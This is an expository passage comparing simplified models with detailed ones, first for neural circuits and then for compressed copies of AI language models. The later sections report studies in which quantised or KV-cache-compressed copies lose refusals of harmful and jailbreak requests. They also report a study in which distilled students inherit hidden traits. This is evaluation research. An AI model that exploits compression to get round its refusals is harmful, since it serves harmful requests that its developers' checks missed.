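| Single-cell responses to a whisker | Rössert and colleagues | Cells differ in timing and direction of response | Strongly correlated with the originals | Mostly kept |
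| Central response to thalamic input | Rössert and colleagues | Reference level | 25% weaker | Altered |
| Response at the edge, below 1.25 mM calcium | Rössert and colleagues | Grows with the stimulus | Hardly changes | Largely lost |
| Reach of correlations | Rössert and colleagues | 284 micrometres | 176 micrometres | Altered |
| Activity between bursts | Rössert and colleagues | Nearly silent | Continues | Lost |
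| Average firing rates | Arkhipov and colleagues | Fitted to recordings | Fitted to the same recordings | Kept |
| Effect of rewiring on angle selectivity | Arkhipov and colleagues | Strength matters more than choice of partner | Same | Kept |
| Cells with no spontaneous spikes | Arkhipov and colleagues | Half or fewer | Three-quarters | Altered |
| Rhythm | Arkhipov and colleagues | About 20 Hz | Largely absent with instant synapses; 10–20 Hz with slower ones | Lost or partly kept |
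| Thalamic share of excitation | Arkhipov and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.53 with instant synapses; 0.68 with slower ones | Altered |
| Firing rates and direction selectivity | *Brain Modeling ToolKit* | Similar to recordings | Similar to recordings | Kept |

One reading is that point neurons are good enough for most questions about circuits. They preserved the main states of the rat circuit and the effect of wiring in the mouse circuit. Arkhipov and colleagues roughly agree, and expect point neurons to be sufficient for the major qualitative features of cortical networks. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* (2026), a study of the rhythm that drives a rat's whiskers, offers further support. It describes a circuit of integrate-and-fire neurons based on an earlier model with detailed ion channels. This simpler circuit still reproduced the interactions between rhythms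 that the researchers wanted to explain, so those interactions do not require particular ion channels.

On this view, a simplified model can be more informative than a detailed one. If a behaviour survives the removal of dendrites and channels, the behaviour does not require them. The argument works only for behaviours that survive, because when one disappears, the removed parts may have been necessary or the simplified model may have been poorly fitted.

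On the other reading, point neurons can produce the right activity for the wrong reasons. The layer 4 circuits had the right average rates with the wrong balance of inputs, and the subthalamic neurons could strengthen or weaken a rhythm depending on which equation described them. These errors matter most when predicting the effect of an intervention, such as silencing a group of cells. Arkhipov and colleagues advise caution about using simplified models to study mechanisms quantitatively. They also expect point neurons to miss nonlinear effects in dendrites that may be critical to how neurons learn and what they respond to.

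Both groups leave open whether better fitting could close the gaps. Rössert and colleagues say the loss of correlation may come from their method or their choice of surrogate. Arkhipov and colleagues do not rule out that integrate-and-fire circuits could match the detailed one, since they fitted only average rates from two short simulations. Much more thorough fitting is now practical. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026), Ito, Haufler and colleagues trained a 67,000-neuron model of the mouse's visual cortex in about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Although trained only on brief responses to moving gratings, the model also matched recordings at new contrasts and for natural scenes.

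Better fitting would probably improve many of the numbers in the table. A modeller who added the thalamic share of excitation to the fitting targets might well recover it, but would first have to know that it mattered. An observable used for fitting also can't serve as an independent test. The evidence so far supports using point neurons to study a circuit's broad states and the effects of its wiring. Their results about the sources of a cell's input, or how far a disturbance spreads near a critical point, should not be trusted unless someone has compared those observables directly.

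To help separate the possible causes, Arkhipov and colleagues propose replacing the detailed neurons with point neurons that keep the Hodgkin-Huxley channels. If the thalamic share then returned to about 0.41, the likely cause of the error would be the loss of the channels at the cell body. If the share stayed too high even after careful fitting, the suspected cause would be the loss of the dendrites and of the synapses' positions along them.

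## Testing matched circuits under heat, drugs and altered excitability

Two circuits can produce the same activity under ordinary conditions and respond differently when those conditions change. The simplified rat circuit, which fired too much at low drive, was a mild case. Stronger evidence comes from the *stomatogastric ganglion*, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder's group at Brandeis University has studied it in dissected tissue, in simulations with realistic ion channels and in models reduced to two equations. This work compared circuits that behave alike but differ internally, as a well-fitted surrogate and its reference do, although it did not replace one kind of neuron model with another.

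The ganglion's *pyloric rhythm*, which helps filter food, consists of three bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker group of three neurons fires first and inhibits the others. As the inhibition wears off, a single neuron called LP fires, followed by a group called PY, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle. The timing of the bursts sets the order in which muscles contract.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

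Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the rhythm with three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY. Each neuron had eight membrane conductances but only one compartment, so it had realistic channels without a realistic shape. The group used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They also gave four of the seven synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, ranging from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. The number of combinations was

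$$(5\times5\times6)\times(5^4\times6^3) = 150\times135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

About a fifth of these 20 million circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. The group then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 real lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 measures of its rhythm, such as the period and the length of each burst, each fell within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. In all, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 per cent of the 20 million.

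The circuits that passed varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the lowest to the highest. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, was nearly always weak. Lobsters' rhythms vary a good deal, so the criteria accepted periods from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Most synapses still covered the full range of strengths when the group selected only circuits within 10 per cent of a chosen circuit on all 15 measures, so the loose criteria do not fully explain the variety.

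*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* more recently found a similar pattern with much simpler model neurons. Seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range, although the circuits' rhythms had closely matched timing.

The 2.2 per cent depends on which values the group chose to combine, so it doesn't estimate how common working circuits are in nature. It also doesn't show whether real circuits vary as much as the modelled ones, a question that *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, 2007) examined critically. Some direct evidence that real circuits vary comes from *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002), which measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs. Each conductance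 varied three- to fourfold across the crabs, though measurement error probably accounts for part of that.

### Why an average of working models can fail

This variation is a problem for modellers who build a typical cell by averaging measurements from many cells. Golowasch and colleagues tested this averaging on simulated neurons, whose conductances they knew exactly. They made 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 fired bursts of exactly one spike. A neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

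To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium conductance to bring the voltage back down after the first and enough sodium conductance to start the second. If either conductance is low, the neuron tends to fire only one spike. The table shows two of the paper's one-spike neurons, which differed only in these two conductances, and the average of those two neurons.

| Neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Which is low? |
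|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 20 | Potassium |
| Second | 50 | 100 | Sodium |
| Average | 225 | 60 | Neither |

Another model in the paper had nearly the average values (229 and 60.2) and fired more than one spike per burst, although its other conductances also differed.

On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons fill an L-shaped region along the two axes. The region is not *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points inside it can pass outside. The average of several points in the region can therefore fall outside it too. Of 500 further models drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired exactly one spike.

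Averaging worked well for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. But separate averages hide how conductances combine, so Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell and plotting them against one another. The rat circuit model avoided this problem by replacing each failed fit with a complete set of parameters from another cell, which kept a working combination together.

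### Heating real crabs

If working circuits differ inside, a large enough disturbance should make them behave differently. Heat is a natural choice for crabs, whose surroundings can change by 10°C in a day. It disturbs the whole circuit because it speeds up some processes more than others. Biologists describe each process by its $Q_{10}$, the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C:

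$$r(T) = r(T_0)\,Q_{10}^{(T-T_0)/10}$$

If two opposing processes balance at 11°C and have $Q_{10}$ values of 1.5 and 3, the second will be twice as strong as the first at 21°C and four times as strong at 31°C.

Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*. They dissected out the nervous system that controls the stomach and heated it from 7 to 31°C in steps of 4°C. Up to 23°C, circuits from all three groups behaved similarly. In the crabs kept at 7°C, the rhythm sped up from 0.73 to 2.79 cycles a second, but each neuron kept firing at almost the same point in the cycle.

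Above 23°C the rhythms broke down at different temperatures and in different ways, though some preparations kept a normal rhythm up to 31°C. In some, LP fell silent while the other neurons kept bursting. In others, the pacemaker and LP fell silent while PY fired continuously. These failures, which the group calls crashes, reversed on cooling, so permanent heat damage cannot explain them. One preparation crashed in much the same way when the group heated it to 31°C a second time, which suggests that how it failed depended on that particular circuit.

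Circuits from the warmest tank were more robust above 23°C, although this difference was almost undetectable in their rhythms at lower temperatures. Weather in the wild had an even larger effect. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) report in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that crabs caught after the unusually warm winter of 2011–12 had normal rhythms at low temperatures, but four preparations from these crabs did not crash until about 36 or 37°C.

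Tang and colleagues infer that the different crashes come from differences in the circuits' channels and synapses, which they did not measure in the crabs they heated. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) tested this inference further by isolating the pacemaker with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks its main synaptic input. They heated 14 isolated pacemakers from 11 to 31°C. Seven crashed, three sped up throughout, and four levelled off or slowed down. In some crashes the oscillation shrank gradually to nothing, while in others it stopped abruptly at full size. The pacemaker alone can therefore produce much of the variety.

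The group then used a reduced model to test whether small differences at 11°C could have such large effects. The model has two equations and three currents and oscillates without producing spikes. When all its processes had the same $Q_{10}$, it never crashed. With unequal values similar to those in nature, it crashed gradually or abruptly, depending on its conductances. Fifteen versions with conductances within 7.5 per cent of a common starting point behaved similarly near 11°C but diverged as the temperature rose.

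In another test, two versions of the reduced model differed only in one conductance (0.0563 versus 0.0639 microsiemens). Both ran at close to one cycle a second at 10 to 11°C, but when heated, one crashed gradually and the other abruptly. The test shows that a modest hidden difference is enough to cause different crashes, but not that it did so in the crabs. Rinberg and colleagues call the model an over-simplified caricature of the real pacemaker.

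### Acid, drugs and extra potassium

Changing the acidity had similar effects to heat. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, changed the pH of the fluid around 15 stomatogastric preparations in steps, from the normal 7.8 down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a 500-fold range of acidity. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 preparations stopped firing. At pH 10.4, some kept a strong rhythm, while in others the rhythm became slow and weak.

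The group ran the same test on 15 preparations of the ganglion that drives the crab's heart. Only six became less rhythmic at pH 5.5, but alkaline fluid disrupted the heart rhythm more than the stomach rhythm. The two ganglia express almost the same set of ion channel genes, so it is hard to predict which stresses a circuit will tolerate from a list of its components.

Testing one stress at a time can also make a circuit look tougher than it is. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated the ganglion in normal, acid and alkaline fluid. The rhythms looked much the same in all three until shortly before they crashed, but they crashed at a lower temperature in acid or alkaline fluid.

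Drugs can remove a single component from a circuit. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature Changes*, researchers used caesium to block a current that activates when a neuron's voltage falls. Without this current, the rhythm no longer sped up reliably when the temperature rose. The effect varied considerably between crabs, probably because some circuits depend on the current more than others.

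Simulations let researchers change any component. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 simulated versions of the circuit with different parameters and similar output. The simulated circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' own conductances. If this is true of other circuits, it is a problem for surrogates, because replacing the neuron model alters the part to which the circuit is more sensitive.

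The potassium experiments are the clearest case of a hidden difference, because they compared each circuit with itself. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) bathed ganglia from 14 crabs in fluid with 2.5 times the normal potassium. This raises the potassium reversal potential in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation by about 22 millivolts, which pushes the neurons' voltage upward. Each exposure lasted 20 minutes, with 20 minutes in normal fluid between exposures.

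The pacemaker neurons first fell silent, even though a higher voltage might be expected to make them fire more. They recovered over several minutes, and did so sooner in the second and third exposures. Between exposures, their bursts had the same frequency and the same number of spikes as before the first one. The faster recovery persisted in all six preparations that then spent three hours in normal fluid. In other preparations, either a period of low potassium or an injected current that lowered the voltage erased it.

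A model fitted to the ordinary rhythm would fit these circuits equally well before and after their first exposure to high potassium. But the circuits respond differently to the second exposure, so a model that always gives the same response must be wrong about at least one of the two.

### When a few equations replace a population

*Population models*, or mean-field models, replace thousands of neurons with a few equations for their collective activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a review from August 2026, concludes that these models suit selected questions, provided researchers validate each step of the reduction. The models it examines most closely assume that the neurons in a population are alike, that their input changes slowly enough for their response to keep up, and that a mean and a variance describe the fluctuations well enough.

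One reduction in the review describes a network of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons with two equations, for the average firing rate and the average voltage. It is mathematically exact, but only if the network is infinitely large, every neuron connects to every other, and excitability varies between neurons according to one particular distribution. In the subthalamic circuit, changing from quadratic to leaky neurons reversed the effect on the rhythm, so an exact reduction of a network built from the wrong point neuron could still lead to the wrong conclusion.

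Other reductions are approximations, and their errors can be hard to see in averages. While re-deriving one family of models, the review's authors found a mistake in the equation for fluctuations, which later models had reused. The equation needed the average of a curved function of the activity, but the original derivation used the function's value at the average activity. For a function $f$ and an activity $x$ with mean $\bar x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the two differ by a curvature term:

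$$\langle f(x)\rangle \approx f(\bar x) + \tfrac12 f''(\bar x)\,\sigma^2$$

For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ and $x$ is equally often 1 and 3, then $f$ of the average $x$ is 4, but the average of $f(x)$ is 5. The missing term was of the same order as terms that the derivation kept. Restoring it changes the predicted fluctuations and the condition under which they remain stable, but not the form of the equation for mean activity. A modeller who checked only average firing rates could easily have missed the mistake. The mistake does not affect the family's whole-brain models, because they leave out internally generated fluctuations.

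*Finite-state Markovian surrogates for long-time neuronal state distributions and firing rates* (Wang, Tao and Xiao, 2026) compares a population model with spiking simulations. The method divides a neuron's possible voltages into small ranges and tracks the share of the population in each. For a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with steady random input, the median error in firing rate was 7 per cent across 3,000 settings.

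They then simulated networks of 300 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons with 5,000 sets of parameters. The simplest version of the surrogate, which assumes that average input is constant, predicted most firing rates well when the group varied the strength or probability of connections. It did worse at very low rates and where activity changed abruptly. It also failed when the group varied how long synaptic input lasts. Predicted rates hardly moved, although the simulated rates varied widely. The reason lies in the equation for $H$, the average number of synaptic events waiting to take effect:

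$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\frac{H}{\tau} + cf$$

Here $\tau$ is the synaptic time constant, $f$ is the firing rate of the sending neurons and $c$ is the average number of connections that deliver each spike. The neuron receives input at the rate $H/\tau$. If $H$ is constant, the left side is zero and $H/\tau = cf$, so the input does not depend on $\tau$. A second version of the surrogate, which lets $H$ change over time, had small errors in most of these cases.

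The reference networks in this benchmark were themselves made of point neurons, so even a perfect score would not show whether the population model matched a circuit with dendrites and realistic channels, let alone an animal.

### Seizure onset as a test

Seizures are a demanding test for a surrogate because a small error in excitability can shift the point at which they begin. In the simple feedback model described earlier, suppose that the feedback is 0.9 in the reference circuit and 3 per cent lower, 0.873, in the surrogate, and that a drug strengthens both by the same percentage. The reference circuit becomes unstable once the increase exceeds 11 per cent, but the surrogate remains stable up to 14.5 per cent. For increases between these limits, a test on the surrogate would wrongly suggest that the drug is safe.

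The population models described here have mostly been tested on things other than seizures. Wang and colleagues compared long-run firing rates, and the whole-brain model at the centre of the 2026 review represents wakefulness, anaesthesia and slow-wave sleep. The closest to a seizure test is the rat circuit's transition to synchronous bursts, which still occurred after its neurons were replaced with simplified ones. However, synchronous bursting in a small patch of cortex differs from a spreading seizure, and disturbances in the simplified circuit did not spread far enough.

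In a direct test, the modeller would raise excitability in the same way in a detailed circuit and its surrogate, without refitting the surrogate. They would record when runaway activity begins, whether it begins gradually or abruptly, and how far excitability must fall before the activity stops. Crab neurons took minutes to adapt to extra potassium, and potassium levels also change in epilepsy, so a simulation of a few seconds could give the wrong answer. One isolated crab pacemaker, held at 35°C, switched back and forth between oscillation and silence. A single run can't locate the threshold near an abrupt transition like that.

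The surrogate must also contain something that corresponds to the change, which is one of the 2026 review's criteria for judging models. A population model with explicit synaptic time constants can represent a drug that prolongs inhibition. A model whose response curve was chosen by the modeller has no obvious way to represent such a drug, and any match would depend on how the modeller translated the drug's effect into the curve.

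### Choosing which disturbances to test

Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that recordings of its normal activity miss. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more adjustable parameters than its output has features, so many different circuits can share one output. A disturbance gives the modeller more features to compare. For instance, injecting current into a network of oscillators shifts the timing of its cycles, and these shifts reveal the strength of individual connections. Prinz and colleagues suggest that many of their working circuits might fail when exposed to the chemicals that modify the ganglion's activity in a living animal.

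A modeller can choose disturbances by looking at what the surrogate leaves out. If the surrogate lacks slow channels, the test should hold the cell at an unusual voltage for a long time. If it lacks dendrites, the test should include both clustered and scattered inputs. This approach would probably have caught several of the errors in the simplified cortical circuits.

Testing under disturbance can't cover everything. Haley and colleagues leave open whether animals that withstand one extreme are less robust to others, so we may learn little from a heat test about how a circuit responds to acid or a drug. Testing every combination of ten conditions at three levels each would take 59,049 tests. The potassium results add a further difficulty, because a circuit's response can depend on what happened to it hours earlier. A modeller can test a surrogate only under disturbances that somebody has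 thought of, and the same limit applies to a researcher who intervenes on an AI model.

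## Compressed copies and simplified internal models of AI networks

Anyone with access to both a compressed network and its original can give them the same input and compare the results, as modellers do with a surrogate neuron and its reference. But the original often serves as the proxy for the copy, rather than the other way round. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that developers usually evaluate the full model, while people run compressed copies of it on phones and laptops.

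### How to shrink a network

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits (binary digits). Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values and four bits allow only 16. In the simplest method, the developer takes a small group of weights, often 64, and spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest weight and the largest. With $b$ bits, the step $s$ between neighbouring values and the stored version $\hat w$ of a weight $w$ are

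$$s=\frac{w_{max}-w_{min}}{2^b-1},\qquad \hat w = w_{min}+s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w-w_{min}}{s}\right)$$

If the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15, four bits allow stored values 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.05. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the spacing, which is 0.01 here but only about 0.0006 with eight bits. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the stored values.

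*Pruning* sets some weights to zero. The simplest version removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda instead ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical strength of the signal that reaches them, so a small weight on a strong input can be kept. Developers can also remove whole layers.

*Distillation* trains a second network, the *student*, to imitate the original, the *teacher*. Suppose that a network gives each possible answer $j$ a score $z_j$. It turns the scores into probabilities by

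$$\sigma_j(z/\tau)=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where the *temperature* $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L=-\tau^2\sum_j\sigma_j(z_t/\tau)\,\log\sigma_j(z_s/\tau)$$

in which $z_t$ are the teacher's scores and $z_s$ the student's. $L$ is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. For example, a teacher with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "car" gives them probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at $\tau=1$, and 51, 31 and 19 per cent at $\tau=4$. The higher temperature gives the student a clearer signal about how the teacher ranks the answers it rejects.

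### Students that disagree with their teachers

A student network can be accurate without closely copying its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured students' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher separately in image classifiers. They gave the student the same design as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99 per cent of new images. On small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80 per cent, even after the group added many synthetic images to the training data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it could not have been a perfect copy.

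The main cause was the training process. In a simpler experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of the images it had trained on, and training for almost 17 times as long raised this to 83 per cent. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5 per cent of the mixture used as the student's starting weights. When the student started further from the teacher's weights, training led to a different solution.

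A student's agreement with its teacher also has to be compared with a baseline, because two models that are each right on 90 per cent of images must agree on at least 80 per cent, whatever they learned from. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement was on images that both networks classified correctly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found only a weak relation between how well a student performs and how closely it agrees with its teacher.

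A student can also pick up traits that its training data do not appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, the risk depends on how the developer trains the student. Either way, the developer would not find signs of the trait by searching the number sequences.

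### Equal accuracy, different answers

Accuracy alone can't show that a quantised or pruned copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, though one might expect it to because it starts from the original's weights. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 600 right. Compression changes 5 per cent of its right answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones, and half of the changed wrong answers become right. The copy also gets 600 right, but 90 of its answers differ from the original's.

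| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 570 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 370 |

The original model and its copy both score exactly 60 per cent, but on 60 questions one is right and the other is wrong. On another 30, both are wrong but give different answers, so 90 answers differ in all.

A compressed copy of a model can be about as accurate as the original and still make different decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that picks the better of two answers. The copy changed 6.37 per cent of the original's decisions. Of these, 94 went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points.

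Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) named these changes *flips* in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counting only answers that go from right to wrong or wrong to right. They compared six quantisation methods on seven tests. Accuracy moved by at most 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Only one of the methods, an 8-bit version of GPTQ, produced few flips. When the group removed layers from a model one by one, flips rose almost linearly while accuracy hardly changed.

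The gains and losses cancel, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right, because the original model usually gives its wrong answers a smaller lead over the alternatives. In one 70-billion-weight model, the probability gap between the first and second choices averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression disturbs each gap, and a small gap is easier to reverse. *The Vulnerability Window* studied the same effect in models that score answers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89 per cent of flips occurred where the original's margin was less than twice the typical size of the disturbance.

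A developer can also estimate the changes from the probabilities the two models give to each possible next word. If the original gives word $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the copy gives it $q(v)$, their *total variation* is

$$TV=\frac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

or the amount of probability that compression has moved from some words to others. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured it in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most likely next word changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. An average of 0.04 would therefore mean that about one word choice in 24 changes.

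The share of word choices that pruning changes does not measure how much those changes matter. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of word choices on school maths problems. The copy pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

Felicio also had both models predict each word from the same preceding text, so the test covered only one step at a time. In ordinary use, a copy continues from its own words, and an early change can alter everything after it. Dutta and colleagues found that 12 to 30 per cent of answers flipped on maths problems requiring several written steps when one method was used to compress models to 8 and 4 bits.

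### Refusals before and after compression

The same cancellation can hide changes in safety-relevant behaviour. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the cache that stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far, but not its weights. It gave several models 320 harmful requests and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

| Bits in cache | Llama-3.1-8B: refused | Llama-3.1-8B: original refusals lost | Mistral-7B: refused | Mistral-7B: original refusals lost |
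|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 65.3% | – | 35.6% | – |
| 8 | 64.4% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 65.0% | 5.3% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 12.0% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 72.2% | 18.4% | 82.5% |

When compressed to 4 bits, Mistral complied with about 23 of the 114 requests that the original model had refused. It also refused about 16 that the original had answered, so its refusal rate fell by only 2 points. At 3 bits, Llama looked safer than the original, but it still answered about 25 requests that the original had refused.

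Compressing a model's weights can sharply reduce how often it refuses harmful requests, even when the quality of its text stays high. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

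The number of bits does not determine the damage. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal in Kadadekar's models by less than 3 points, according to an automated judge. The measured damage also depends on the test. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found two quantisation methods about equally safe on one set of prompts, but AWQ reduced safety more than the other method on another set.

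### Rounding errors of the same size

To find out why copies differ so much, Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies on two tests. On the first, which used jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 per cent of the time and its copy 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance doesn't simply mean it was safer. On the second test, according to an automated judge, 24.2 per cent of replies from the Qwen2.5-3B copy contained harmful content, compared with 18.0 per cent from the original. The third model did not change significantly on either test.

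Perhaps any disturbance of that size would push each model the same way. To test this, Kaya took the rounding error $E=\hat W-W$ for each matrix of weights $W$ and built other versions of the model with altered errors:

- the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights
- random noise of the same overall size
- the real error multiplied by a number $a$, giving weights $W+aE$, with $a$ set to −1, ½ or 2.

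The shuffled and random errors shifted both models sometimes one way and sometimes the other, and their average effect was close to zero. The effect of the real error grew roughly in proportion to $a$, and its estimated direction reversed when $a$ was −1. How the models changed therefore depended largely on which weights received which errors. However, six random versions of each model give only a rough average, and for Llama the three shuffled versions alone averaged almost half the drop caused by the real error.

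This agrees with the earlier formula for connection errors in a trained network, and means a developer can't judge a copy by the size of its rounding error. A common check on the copy's language ability would not help much either. At half the real error, the probability Llama assigned to ordinary text had hardly changed, but the model already complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often.

### Errors in the measuring tool

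Some reported effects of compression come from the test itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write a measured change as

$$\Delta_{meas}=\Delta_{true}+\Delta_{inst}$$

where $\Delta_{inst}$ is the change in the measuring tool's own error between the original and the copy. If a tool makes the same kind of error on both, it can shrink a real difference but cannot create or reverse one. If compression changes how often the tool errs, it can do either. For example, a program that detects refusals by looking for certain phrases would report a fall in refusals if compression merely led the model to phrase them differently. The group's own first detector missed one family's refusals because of a curly apostrophe.

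In tests of eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, 4-bit quantisation reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.7 points on average, as measured by a corrected phrase detector. Calibrating against two human annotators' labels gave an estimated 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance. But up to 28 per cent of the prompts changed outcome in a single model.

The scoring method can determine whether compression appears to raise or lower a model's accuracy. On the same 2,000 questions about recognising false statements, 4-bit quantisation changed one model's accuracy by +9.8, +0.8, −7.3 or −13.6 points, depending on how the researchers turned the model's probabilities into an answer.

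Abbas and colleagues also examined *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation lowered models' confidence in the right answer, mostly where confidence was already low. In the small models, 11 of 80 measured changes in calibration were too large to be easily explained by chance, compared with about four expected by chance. The changes had no consistent direction.

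### Replacing layers with readable features

Interpretability researchers replace parts of a network with substitutes that are easier to understand. A typical language model alternates *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the text, with *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. Individual units in an MLP layer are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

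At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It contains millions of *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a single recognisable concept. At layer $\ell$, the features read the model's internal signal $x^\ell$ and produce activities

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{enc}\,x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The substitute then estimates the MLP layer's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

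$$\hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, and penalises active features so that only a few are active at once. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each piece of text. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent.

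The group then replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's estimates and kept the attention layers. This *replacement model* chose the same next word as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts where the original predicted the correct word with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors can compound in the replacement model because each layer works on signals that earlier substitutes have already distorted, much as a free-running surrogate neuron works from its own past predictions.

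To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a *local replacement model*. They fixed the attention patterns at the original model's values and added the missing part $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ back at each layer as an *error term*. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because even an untrained transcoder would match exactly with large enough error terms.

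The *replacement score* is a more informative measure. It is the share of influence on the output that passes only through features, without passing through an error term. The score was 0.61 in one example from the group, compared with 0.37 for transcoders that each write only to their own layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a newer training method that raised the average score by 0.04 by letting the number of active features vary between layers.

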